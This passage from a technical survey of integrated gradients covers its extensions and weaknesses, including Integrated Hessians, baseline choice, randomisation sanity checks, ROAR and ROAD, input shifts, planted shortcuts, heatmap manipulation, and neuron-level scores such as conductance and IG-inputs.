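All these variants give each input a single number, which cannot show whether two inputs had their effect separately or together. Sundararajan and colleagues left this question open. Integrated Hessians addresses it by applying integrated gradients twice. The attribution to input i is itself a function of all the inputs, so we can divide it among them in the same way. For two different inputs i and j, the result is

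Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · [∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

Each input also has a term Γᵢᵢ for its own effect. Completeness holds at both levels, because the terms for input i sum to its integrated gradient, and all the terms together sum to the change in output. Linearity and implementation invariance also hold.

In the earlier example of F = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), integrated gradients gives 3 to each variable. Integrated Hessians splits each 3 into 1.5 for the variable itself and 1.5 for its interaction with the other. This split is debatable because neither variable has any effect while the other is zero, so we could reasonably call the whole output an interaction.

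A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so a numerical estimate would find no interactions. The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU with a close, smooth approximation, which means explaining a slightly different network. The number of interaction terms also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

### Recent comparisons and sharper heatmaps

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces another path for images and tests it with three baselines on 500 ImageNet images, using a small classifier, ResNet18. The score, DiffID, combines Insertion and Deletion, and higher is better.

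| Method | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The new method has the highest average score and varies least. But Guided IG scores highest with the average colour, and ordinary integrated gradients scores higher than Guided IG with the blurred image. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline from zero to a blurred image raises the score by 0.147, while switching to Guided IG with the zero baseline raises it by 0.098. Someone who compares methods using only one baseline could therefore credit a new path with an improvement that a different baseline would also have produced. The score has the problems that Picard and colleagues found in Insertion and Deletion, so these results also depend on how the test removes pixels.

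*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) used synthetic data with a known boundary between the classes, which makes it easier to see why different baselines give different attributions. For the same data point, a well-chosen baseline gave only positive attributions, but with a poorly chosen one, other parts of the boundary influenced the gradients and distorted the attributions.

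Many of the variants produce cleaner pictures, which is partly what they were designed to do. Guided IG, for example, chooses a path along which the individual contributions are small. Whether a cleaner picture is also more accurate depends on what the network uses. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with an altered version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They set the brightness of each image's top left corner according to the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9, and trained a network that reached over 99% accuracy. An edge detector with some smoothing produced a neat outline of the digit, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, even though most people would prefer the outline.

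Even here, the attribution depends on the baseline. The corner is black in images of 0, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would assign it zero attribution in those images, even though the network uses the black corner to distinguish 0 from other digits.

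## Experiments that alter the model or the data

Sturmfels and colleagues planted a clue in the corner of the MNIST digits, so they knew one thing that their network relied on. Other experiments also change the network, its training data or its input in a known way, then check whether the attributions respond as they should. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and use convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, so their numbers do not describe current language models. But several of the flaws they found come from the attribution formula or the test itself, and those can recur in any network.

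### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation that depends on what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They randomised the output layer, then the block below it, and so on in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. At each stage, they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

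Randomising the network's layers changed plain gradients, as it should, but hardly changed guided backpropagation, even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomised, and the absolute values of the attributions still resembled the originals. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

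In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The signs of the integrated gradients changed, but the digit remained clearly visible, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

They explain this as a result of multiplying by the input. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, integrated gradients gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Suppose that half of an image's pixels are 0 and half are 1, the baseline is 0, and every weight is randomly either +1 or −1. A picture of the absolute attributions then reproduces the image exactly, whatever the weights are, even though the signed attributions from two random sets of weights have an expected correlation of zero.

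Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison uses signed attributions. Binder, Weber and colleagues cite this result in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that after randomising only the last layer of an Inception model, the rank correlation for integrated gradients was near zero. The original experiment therefore supports a warning about heatmaps that discard the sign, but it does not show that integrated gradients ignores the model.

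### Why a heatmap may rightly stay the same

An unchanged heatmap does not always mean the attribution method is faulty, because a random network and a trained one may respond to the same part of an image. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks' heatmaps could reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for untrained networks.

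Guided backpropagation failed the original test but passed this one, which shows that the result depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld tested only that method and plain gradients, so their experiment does not directly show that integrated gradients would pass. They also point out that if both methods pass on a better-chosen task, the test may be too easy to help choose between them.

Binder and colleagues found two further reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. One is that the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look, falls when the values in corresponding patches are uncorrelated. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore score almost perfectly, and noisy gradients get some of the same advantage.

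Randomising a model from the top down leaves its lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, the layers above can't either, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of equal size, then by the researchers' formula, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of letting the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one.

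Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap barely changed, which was correct because the scores had stayed similar. A transformer's residual stream bypasses every layer in the same way, so randomising a single layer should also leave part of an accurate explanation unchanged.

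The ranking of methods depended heavily on the test. Guided backpropagation did worse than integrated gradients in randomisation tests, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues replaced the top-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches. They admit that the blurring test is also flawed, because the altered images are partly implausible. They advise using randomisation only to check whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all.

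*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to the heatmaps that an image transformer produces by design. After randomisation, the heatmaps had a low rank correlation with the originals, which the paper takes to suggest that they highlight the regions the model uses. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

### Removing pixels and retraining

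Deletion tests, as mentioned earlier, show the network images unlike those it trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to solve this with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
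3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

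The experiment used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, on Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and on Birdsnap (photographs of bird species), with five training runs for each condition. Integrated gradients used a black baseline and 25 steps. The results for Birdsnap, where accuracy on unaltered images was 66.7%, are typical:

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy with 10% removed | With 50% removed | With 90% removed |
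|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 59.7 | 56.3 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 62.1 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.8 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 66.1 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| Squared SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 40.9 | 33.4 | 14.9 |
| VarGrad with integrated gradients | 40.2 | 34.1 | 16.4 |

Integrated gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three datasets and at every level of removal. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares the attributions from each noisy copy before averaging them, did far better than random, and so did VarGrad, which takes their variance. Two later studies ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and also found that integrated gradients performed poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels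 had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that the method did poorly despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

Part of this failure comes from the signs of the attributions. Integrated gradients ranks the most negative attributions last, so those pixels remain when ROAR removes 90% of the image. The network may rely heavily on them as evidence against a class, and a new network could learn a lot from them. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the attributions, which ranks them by size regardless of sign, made integrated gradients slightly better than random. Squaring alone does not explain the much larger gains from squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

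A deeper problem is that ROAR trains a new network, while the attributions describe the old one. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value, that either is enough to identify the class, and that the original network uses only one of them. A correct attribution gives that pixel all the credit. When ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the other, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone, so they try several levels of removal. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly redundant, as suggested by the 63.5% accuracy of a network trained on a random tenth of them.

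### Information in the pattern of removal

The shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, ROAR covers it with a flat colour, and the new network learns to look for the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the method a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x̃ the image after the gaps have been filled. Then

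I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃)

The left side is what the new network can learn about the class, which determines its accuracy. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. With a flat filling colour, the image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

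The leak was very large. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on only the masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

Rong and colleagues fix this by filling each gap with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. To check this, they ran the test twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first, and compared how the two versions ranked eight attribution methods. The correlation between the rankings was −0.01 with a flat colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. They therefore dropped it, which cut the computing time by about 99%. They call the resulting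 method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

The new filling changed which variants performed well. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and the model was retrained, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad went from last in its family to first. Plain integrated gradients came second, ahead of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, the variants that had done well in the original ROAR experiment. The two studies used different datasets, and the later one did not include a random ranking among its eight methods, so we can't tell whether integrated gradients would now beat chance on ImageNet. But the claim that squaring greatly improves integrated gradients no longer looks secure.

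*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a workshop in 2026) reports that ROAD, like ROAR, is biased towards blurry heatmaps. Blurring a finished heatmap adds no information about the network, so if blurring raises the score, the score is partly measuring something else. There was an earlier sign of this in the 2021 CIFAR-10 study. Two rival methods scored slightly higher than the study's own method, and its researchers suspected this was because the rivals' heatmaps were smoother. When they smoothed their own heatmaps, the difference largely disappeared.

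### Shifting the input

Some changes to the data should leave an explanation unchanged. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant m to every image and adjust the network to cancel it. A neuron in the first layer computes wx + b, so replacing x with x + m and b with b − wm gives the same result. All later activations, the prediction and the gradient therefore stay the same.

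In "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods", Kindermans et al. trained a network on MNIST images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then made a second version for the same images with values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. Input times gradient and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different heatmaps, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the data.

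They defeated this baseline too, with a shift that differed from pixel to pixel. They drew a cat and solved for a shift that would make the gradient times the shifted input look like the drawing. They limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit remained visible. With either baseline, integrated gradients then showed a cat when explaining a digit, although the network's predictions had not changed.

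The problem lies more with the baseline than with the integral. If we add the same shift to the baseline, every point on the path from x′ + m to x + m has the same gradient as the matching point on the original path, and the attributions are identical. The cat appears only because the shifted image contains it and the baseline does not. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to cancel the shift would also have prevented many of the failures, but would not handle every possible transformation.

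The practical risk is using zeros as a baseline without checking what zero represents. Many image systems subtract the average colour before the first layer, so zeros at that layer represent grey rather than black. A person would notice a cat in a heatmap of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice a similar error in audio or text.

### Planting a shortcut

Networks often learn shortcuts, such as recognising birds by the sky behind them, and finding these shortcuts is one of the main proposed uses of attributions. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted such a shortcut by placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then training a small network to tell them apart. The network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

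The attributions did reveal the model's reliance on the background. The researchers used SSIM to compare them with an ideal heatmap that gives all the credit to the background. An SSIM of 1 is a perfect match, and random heatmaps score almost 0. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, the highest of 15 methods. Mislabelled training images were much harder to find. After the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the heatmaps for the affected images looked much the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels.

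In a user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Each saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Heatmap shown | Median rating, normal model | Median rating, model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

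The median rating with integrated gradients was no lower for the faulty model, even though most participants said that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. This was a small study of one task, and medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Still, an attribution can contain evidence of a fault without leading people to reject the model. With the mislabelled data, people did reject the model, but mostly because of its wrong predictions.

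The researchers knew to look for the sky and the bamboo, which someone inspecting a real model would not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested methods on shortcuts that the user does not know about. The methods did poorly, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions sometimes also pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022), however, argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Studies like these can compare a model trained with the shortcut to one trained without it, which makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, where a user normally has only one model.

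The version of integrated gradients also matters. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built a model with a known shortcut and found that integrated gradients with squared SmoothGrad outperformed the plain version in the paper's own accuracy tests. This agrees with the original ROAR results but not with the CIFAR-10 results obtained with the new filling method.

### Manipulating the heatmap

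*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that tiny changes to an image can alter its heatmap drastically without changing the predicted class. The attack worked on plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In its examples, which *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces, a person cannot see the change to the photograph, but the heatmap moves to clearly irrelevant parts of the image.

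Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and altered images to produce heatmaps of their choosing. One heatmap showed a written message that the explanation had been manipulated, though the network's output barely changed. They related this to the geometry of the network, derived a limit on how far an attacker can change an explanation, and proposed ways to make explanations more robust.

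Integrated gradients can be vulnerable to small changes in the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), for example, it gives all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller input. Moving from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) therefore shifts the entire attribution from x₁ to x₂, although the output is 1 at both points. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions.

Both attributions in this example are correct, because a different input is the smaller one at each point. The 2017 paper makes a similar point about its own results. A heatmap describes the network at the altered image, where the gradients may be different, so the attack does not prove that the attribution method is broken. However, a heatmap for one image may not apply to another that looks identical, and someone who controls the input could mislead an auditor. The researchers searched for these worst cases,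 so the results don't show how often ordinary noise has the same effect.

### What each design can establish

| Experiment | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising weights or labels | Whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned | Which of two methods that pass is more accurate |
| Removing pixels and retraining (ROAR) | How well a new network can classify the altered images | Which pixels the original network used |
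| Removing pixels with a less detectable filling (ROAD) | How much the original network's accuracy falls without the top-ranked pixels | Whether a higher score reflects accuracy or only a blurrier heatmap |
| Shifting the input | Whether attributions depend on how the data are encoded | Whether attributions are accurate once the baseline moves with the data |
| Planting a shortcut | Whether attributions highlight a cause that the researchers know about | Whether a user would notice an unknown one |
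| Perturbing the image | Whether someone can change a heatmap without changing the prediction | Whether either heatmap is wrong, or how often this happens by accident |

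## Extending integrated gradients to internal units

The experiments above attribute the network's output only to parts of its input. To explain what happens inside a network, we need to score its internal units, and the 2017 definition does not specify how. It requires a path from the baseline values to the actual ones. For a neuron, running the network on the baseline and on the actual input gives the endpoints of this path, but not the points between them. We can move the network's input in a straight line and let the neuron's activation change as a result, or set the activation directly. If we set it directly, we must also decide whether to hold the other neurons fixed or change them at the same time.

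Researchers have tried all of these options, and the scores can differ by a factor of three even in a network with two hidden units.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the original path and worked out how much of each input's attribution flows through each neuron. Suppose that the input affects the output only through a layer of neurons y₁, …, yₘ. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to input i is a sum over those neurons:

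∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients splits the attribution into one term per neuron:

Condᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′). We can arrange these terms in a grid, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row adds up to that input's integrated gradient, and each column adds up to that neuron's total conductance. The whole grid adds up to F(x) − F(x′), so conductance satisfies completeness within a layer. The conductances in each later layer add up to the same total, so adding them across layers would count it more than once.

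A single MLP layer in a transformer doesn't meet the starting condition, because the residual stream carries information around it. So the conductances of its neurons add up only to the part of the attribution that flows through that MLP.

The separate terms can help show what a neuron does. Dhamdhere and colleagues searched a convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of reviews and found three filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions) through which the words "not good" received a lot of attribution. Among about 4,000 other sentences, those with high conductance for these filters mostly contained negation or otherwise weakened a claim. This suggests that the network has filters for negation, although the researchers did not test this by altering the sentences.

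Computing the whole grid requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly, and limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the column totals can be computed without the grid. As α increases, the activation of neuron j changes at the speed

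dyⱼ/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ

Summing the conductance formula over the inputs therefore gives

Condⱼ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (dyⱼ/dα) dα

This is a path method applied to the hidden layer. Its path is the curve that the layer's activations follow while the input moves in a straight line. To estimate the integral, we multiply the gradient at each step by the neuron's change since the previous step, then add up the results:

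Condⱼ(x) ≈ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ [∂F/∂yⱼ at step k] · [yⱼ at step k − yⱼ at step k − 1]

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, which cover every neuron at once, so this version takes about as much compute as ordinary integrated gradients. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to a transformer that scores how relevant a document is to a search query.

The curve can double back, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. For example, let x go from 0 to 2, with y₁ = x, y₂ = 2x − x² and F = y₁·y₂. The second unit rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. Its conductance is −4/3, and the first unit's is 4/3. These sum to 0 because the output is 0 at both ends. But y₂ has the same activation at the baseline and at the input, so patching one value into the other run would change nothing. A large conductance therefore does not guarantee that patching the unit will have an effect.

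### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a simpler score at about the same time. The internal influence of a neuron is its average slope,

χⱼ = E[∂F/∂yⱼ]

where the average is over any distribution of inputs the user chooses. This could be a single photograph, every photograph of a cat, or the points on the line between a baseline and an input. The user also chooses the output. For the score of "sports car" minus the score of "convertible", the most influential unit in one layer responded to the part of the picture that contained the car's hard top.

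Leino and colleagues prove that, for inputs, this average is the only measure that satisfies three axioms. First, in a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. Second, influence must depend only on the slopes at points in the chosen distribution, so the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs does not affect the result. Third, the influence for a mixture of distributions must be the same mixture of the influences for each distribution. Two further axioms extend the result to internal units.

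The first axiom makes internal influence a measure of sensitivity. In the investor's model from the background section, the influences would be 1.05 and 10, regardless of the amounts invested. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that such a score can have the wrong sign. For example, let y = −x and F = y, and let x go from 0 to 1. The output falls from 0 to −1, but the internal influence of y is +1. Its conductance is −1, which matches the change in output.

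Leino and colleagues reply that this criticism assumes completeness, which they see no reason to require of a measure of influence. They add that even game theorists, who do divide totals among players, sometimes use an index without this property. Both numbers in the example are correct, because increasing y would raise the output and the actual decrease in y lowered it. Which number to use depends on whether the user wants to know how the output would respond to a change in the unit or how the unit contributed to the output.

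### IG-inputs and IG-activations

Two later methods, both designed for finding circuits in language models, usually take a second prompt as the baseline.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, interpolate the token embeddings between the two prompts. They average the gradient along the way and multiply by the unit's total change. This is IG-inputs:

IG-inputsⱼ = (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂yⱼ dα, with the network's input at x′ + α(x − x′)

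It equals the internal influence along that line multiplied by the unit's change from baseline. Hanna and colleagues use it mainly to score connections between components. For a connection, the change is in the sending component's output, and the gradient is with respect to the receiving component's input.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, leave the prompt alone and interpolate the activation itself. This is IG-activations:

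IG-activationsⱼ = (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂yⱼ dα, with the unit's activation set to y′ⱼ + α(yⱼ − y′ⱼ)

They use ten steps and apply the method to SAE features. When there is no suitable second prompt, they interpolate from zero.

IG-activations takes more compute than IG-inputs. A single set of interpolated inputs gives the IG-inputs scores for the whole network, but IG-activations needs a new set of passes for each layer, because changing the activations in one layer also changes those in every later layer.

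### One network, several answers

These definitions give different results even in a small network. Let x go from 0 to 2, with y₁ = x, y₂ = x² and F = y₁·y₂. The hidden units go from (0, 0) to (2, 4), and the output goes from 0 to 8.

| Score | Score for y₁ | Score for y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change times one gradient, at the input | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Change times one gradient, at the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
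| Internal influence along the line | 4/3 | 1 | 7/3 |
| Conductance | 8/3 | 16/3 | 8 |
| IG-inputs | 8/3 | 4 | 20/3 |
| IG-activations, both units together | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| IG-activations, each unit alone | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Only conductance and interpolating both units together satisfy completeness. They divide the same total differently because they follow different paths. Each unit's share can be shown as an area, as in the square that Lerma and Lucas used. Here the total is 8, the area of a rectangle 2 wide and 4 high, with y₁ on the horizontal axis. As x increases, the units follow the curve y₂ = y₁². The area under the curve, 8/3, is y₁'s conductance, and the area above it, 16/3, is y₂'s. Interpolating both activations together follows a straight line instead, which cuts the rectangle in half and gives each unit 4.

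The straight line passes through states that the network cannot produce. Halfway along, the activations are (1, 2), which is impossible because y₂ is always the square of y₁. Conductance and IG-inputs avoid this problem inside the network because they use only activations that some input causes. For text, though, that input is an unrealistic blend of two embeddings.

If the rest of the network were linear in the layer's activations, the gradient would be constant and every method in the table except internal influence would give the same scores. The differences come from interactions between the units and from nonlinear functions later in the network.

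### Interpolating alone or together

When we interpolate y₁ alone from 0 to 2, y₂ stays at 4, so the output 4·y₁ rises from 0 to 8. The integral gives y₁ a score of 8, which is also how much the output would fall if we patched y₁ back to 0. This equality holds for any unit interpolated alone in a smooth network, as the background section explained for inputs.

This makes it rather pointless to integrate exactly over one unit alone, because once we have the original output, a single forward pass with the patched activation gives the same number without gradients.

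IG-activations saves computation only if the same passes can score many units. Marks and colleagues explain that they can score any number of units that do not depend on each other, so the computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. But such units can still interact later in the network. In the example, neither y₁ nor y₂ affects the other, but the output multiplies them. If we interpolate both in the same passes, each gets a score of 4, although patching either one changes the output by 8.

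The published formulas for IG-activations, including the one in Arora and colleagues' study of neuron circuits, set only one unit's activation. But the method needs as little compute as Marks and colleagues describe only if it moves a whole layer at once. Each unit's score is then its share of the effect of patching the entire layer, which may not be a good estimate of the effect of patching that unit alone. The shares add up to the full difference between the two prompts if all the information passes through the layer, but for a single MLP they add up only to the effect of patching that MLP.

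Shares can be more useful than patching effects when units are redundant, like the two inputs of 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) in the background section. If two hidden units are redundant in this way, interpolating each alone gives scores of 0 and 0, while interpolating them together gives ½ and ½. Someone looking for a circuit would find both units using the joint scores but miss both using the separate ones.

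### Is IG-inputs a flawed version of conductance?

In an appendix, Arora and colleagues argue that conductance is probably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to internal units, because it keeps the original path and only adds the chain rule. They describe IG-inputs as nearly the same method with a "misspecified" path integral. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation during that step. IG-inputs averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change in activation, as if the activation had changed at a constant rate along the path.

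The example shows when this matters. The unit y₁ moves at a constant speed, so the two methods agree on 8/3. But y₂ = x² changes slowly at first and quickly near the end, when its gradient is largest. IG-inputs gives the early, small gradients too much weight, and its score is 4 instead of 16/3. In general,

Condⱼ − IG-inputsⱼ = Cov(∂F/∂yⱼ, dyⱼ/dα)

where the covariance is over points spread evenly along the path. The methods agree if the unit's speed is constant, as Arora and colleagues say, but also if its gradient is constant, or if the two vary without any correlation.

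The criticism is correct if the aim is to divide the output among the units. But Hanna and colleagues introduced IG-inputs to improve on a one-gradient estimate of activation patching. For that purpose, the correct score in the example is 8 for each unit, so conductance is wrong too. Conductance is closer than IG-inputs for y₂, but in the earlier example, where y₂ rises and returns to 0, IG-inputs correctly gives y₂ a score of zero and conductance does not. So although losing completeness is a defect, it doesn't show that IG-inputs is worse at finding circuits.

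Experiments could show whether the difference matters in practice. Arora and colleagues complain that recent benchmarks leave out conductance, but their own benchmark table includes IG-inputs and IG-activations and leaves it out too. Hanna and colleagues compared IG-inputs with several ways of interpolating activations and found that it did about as well as the layer-by-layer version, but they did not test conductance either.

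### Tests of conductance by ablation

In a further comparison of conductance with the older scores, Dhamdhere and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 sentences from reviews. They ablated filters one at a time and correlated the drop in the output with each score. For the photographs, they tested the ten highest-scoring filters.

| Score | Correlation, image network | Correlation, sentiment network |
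|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Internal influence did poorly because it leaves out how much each unit changed. In the sentiment network, this missing factor was mostly negative, which the researchers say explains the negative correlation. Gradient times activation did best, but they call this advantage artificial because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a discrete gradient. That is a fair defence of conductance as a way to divide the output, but gradient times activation still predicted single ablations best, and it needs the least computation of the gradient methods.

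The ablation may also have disadvantaged conductance. It set each filter's activation to zero, the baseline that gradient times activation assumes. Conductance measures change from the filter's activation on a black image or an all-zero embedding, which may not be zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues removed this mismatch in a test on a small MNIST network. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and set them all to those values at once. They compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean absolute error was 458 for conductance and 457 for the change in activation times a single gradient. In the second, it was between 255 and 256 for both. DeepLIFT with its default settings had lower errors, 422 and 146, and ran far faster. Integration gave no advantage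 here, but they warn against generalising from this result because a single gradient can fail badly when a network saturates. Completeness does not guarantee a small error in such a test, since it fixes only the sum of the scores for the whole layer, not the sum for the ablated neurons.

Conductance did better than internal influence when Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated several filters in the image network. They had to ablate an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters, starting with the highest conductance, to change the predicted class, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images.

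They also used the scores to choose filters for a new classifier. For each of four sets of five ImageNet classes, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of the top-scoring filters. With five filters, its average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance led gradient times activation by only 88% to 84%. These results show that filters with high conductance carry information about the class. They are weaker evidence of how much the original network relied on those filters, because the new classifier learns its own weights.

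### Neurons responsible for part of an image

Lundstrom and colleagues extend conductance to a question about one region of an attribution map. If integrated gradients highlights a face, for example, which internal neurons are responsible for that? Their score for neuron j and a patch of pixels S is the sum of the conductance terms for those pixels:

Condₛⱼ(x) = Σᵢ∈ₛ Condᵢⱼ(x)

To avoid computing every term, they follow a path that changes the whole image, but at each point they nudge only the patch's pixels, in the direction of their change from the baseline, and record how much the neuron's activation changes. They estimate the score by multiplying each change by the gradient of the model's output with respect to the neuron, then adding up the steps with suitable scaling. A neuron's scores for the patch and for the rest of the image should add up to its total conductance, which provides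 a check on whether they used enough steps.

They first tested ordinary conductance on ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, by setting neurons to zero in order of their average conductance. In a convolutional layer, zeroing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while zeroing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than zeroing neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer the order hardly mattered, perhaps because a classifier with 1,000 classes spreads importance evenly across that layer.

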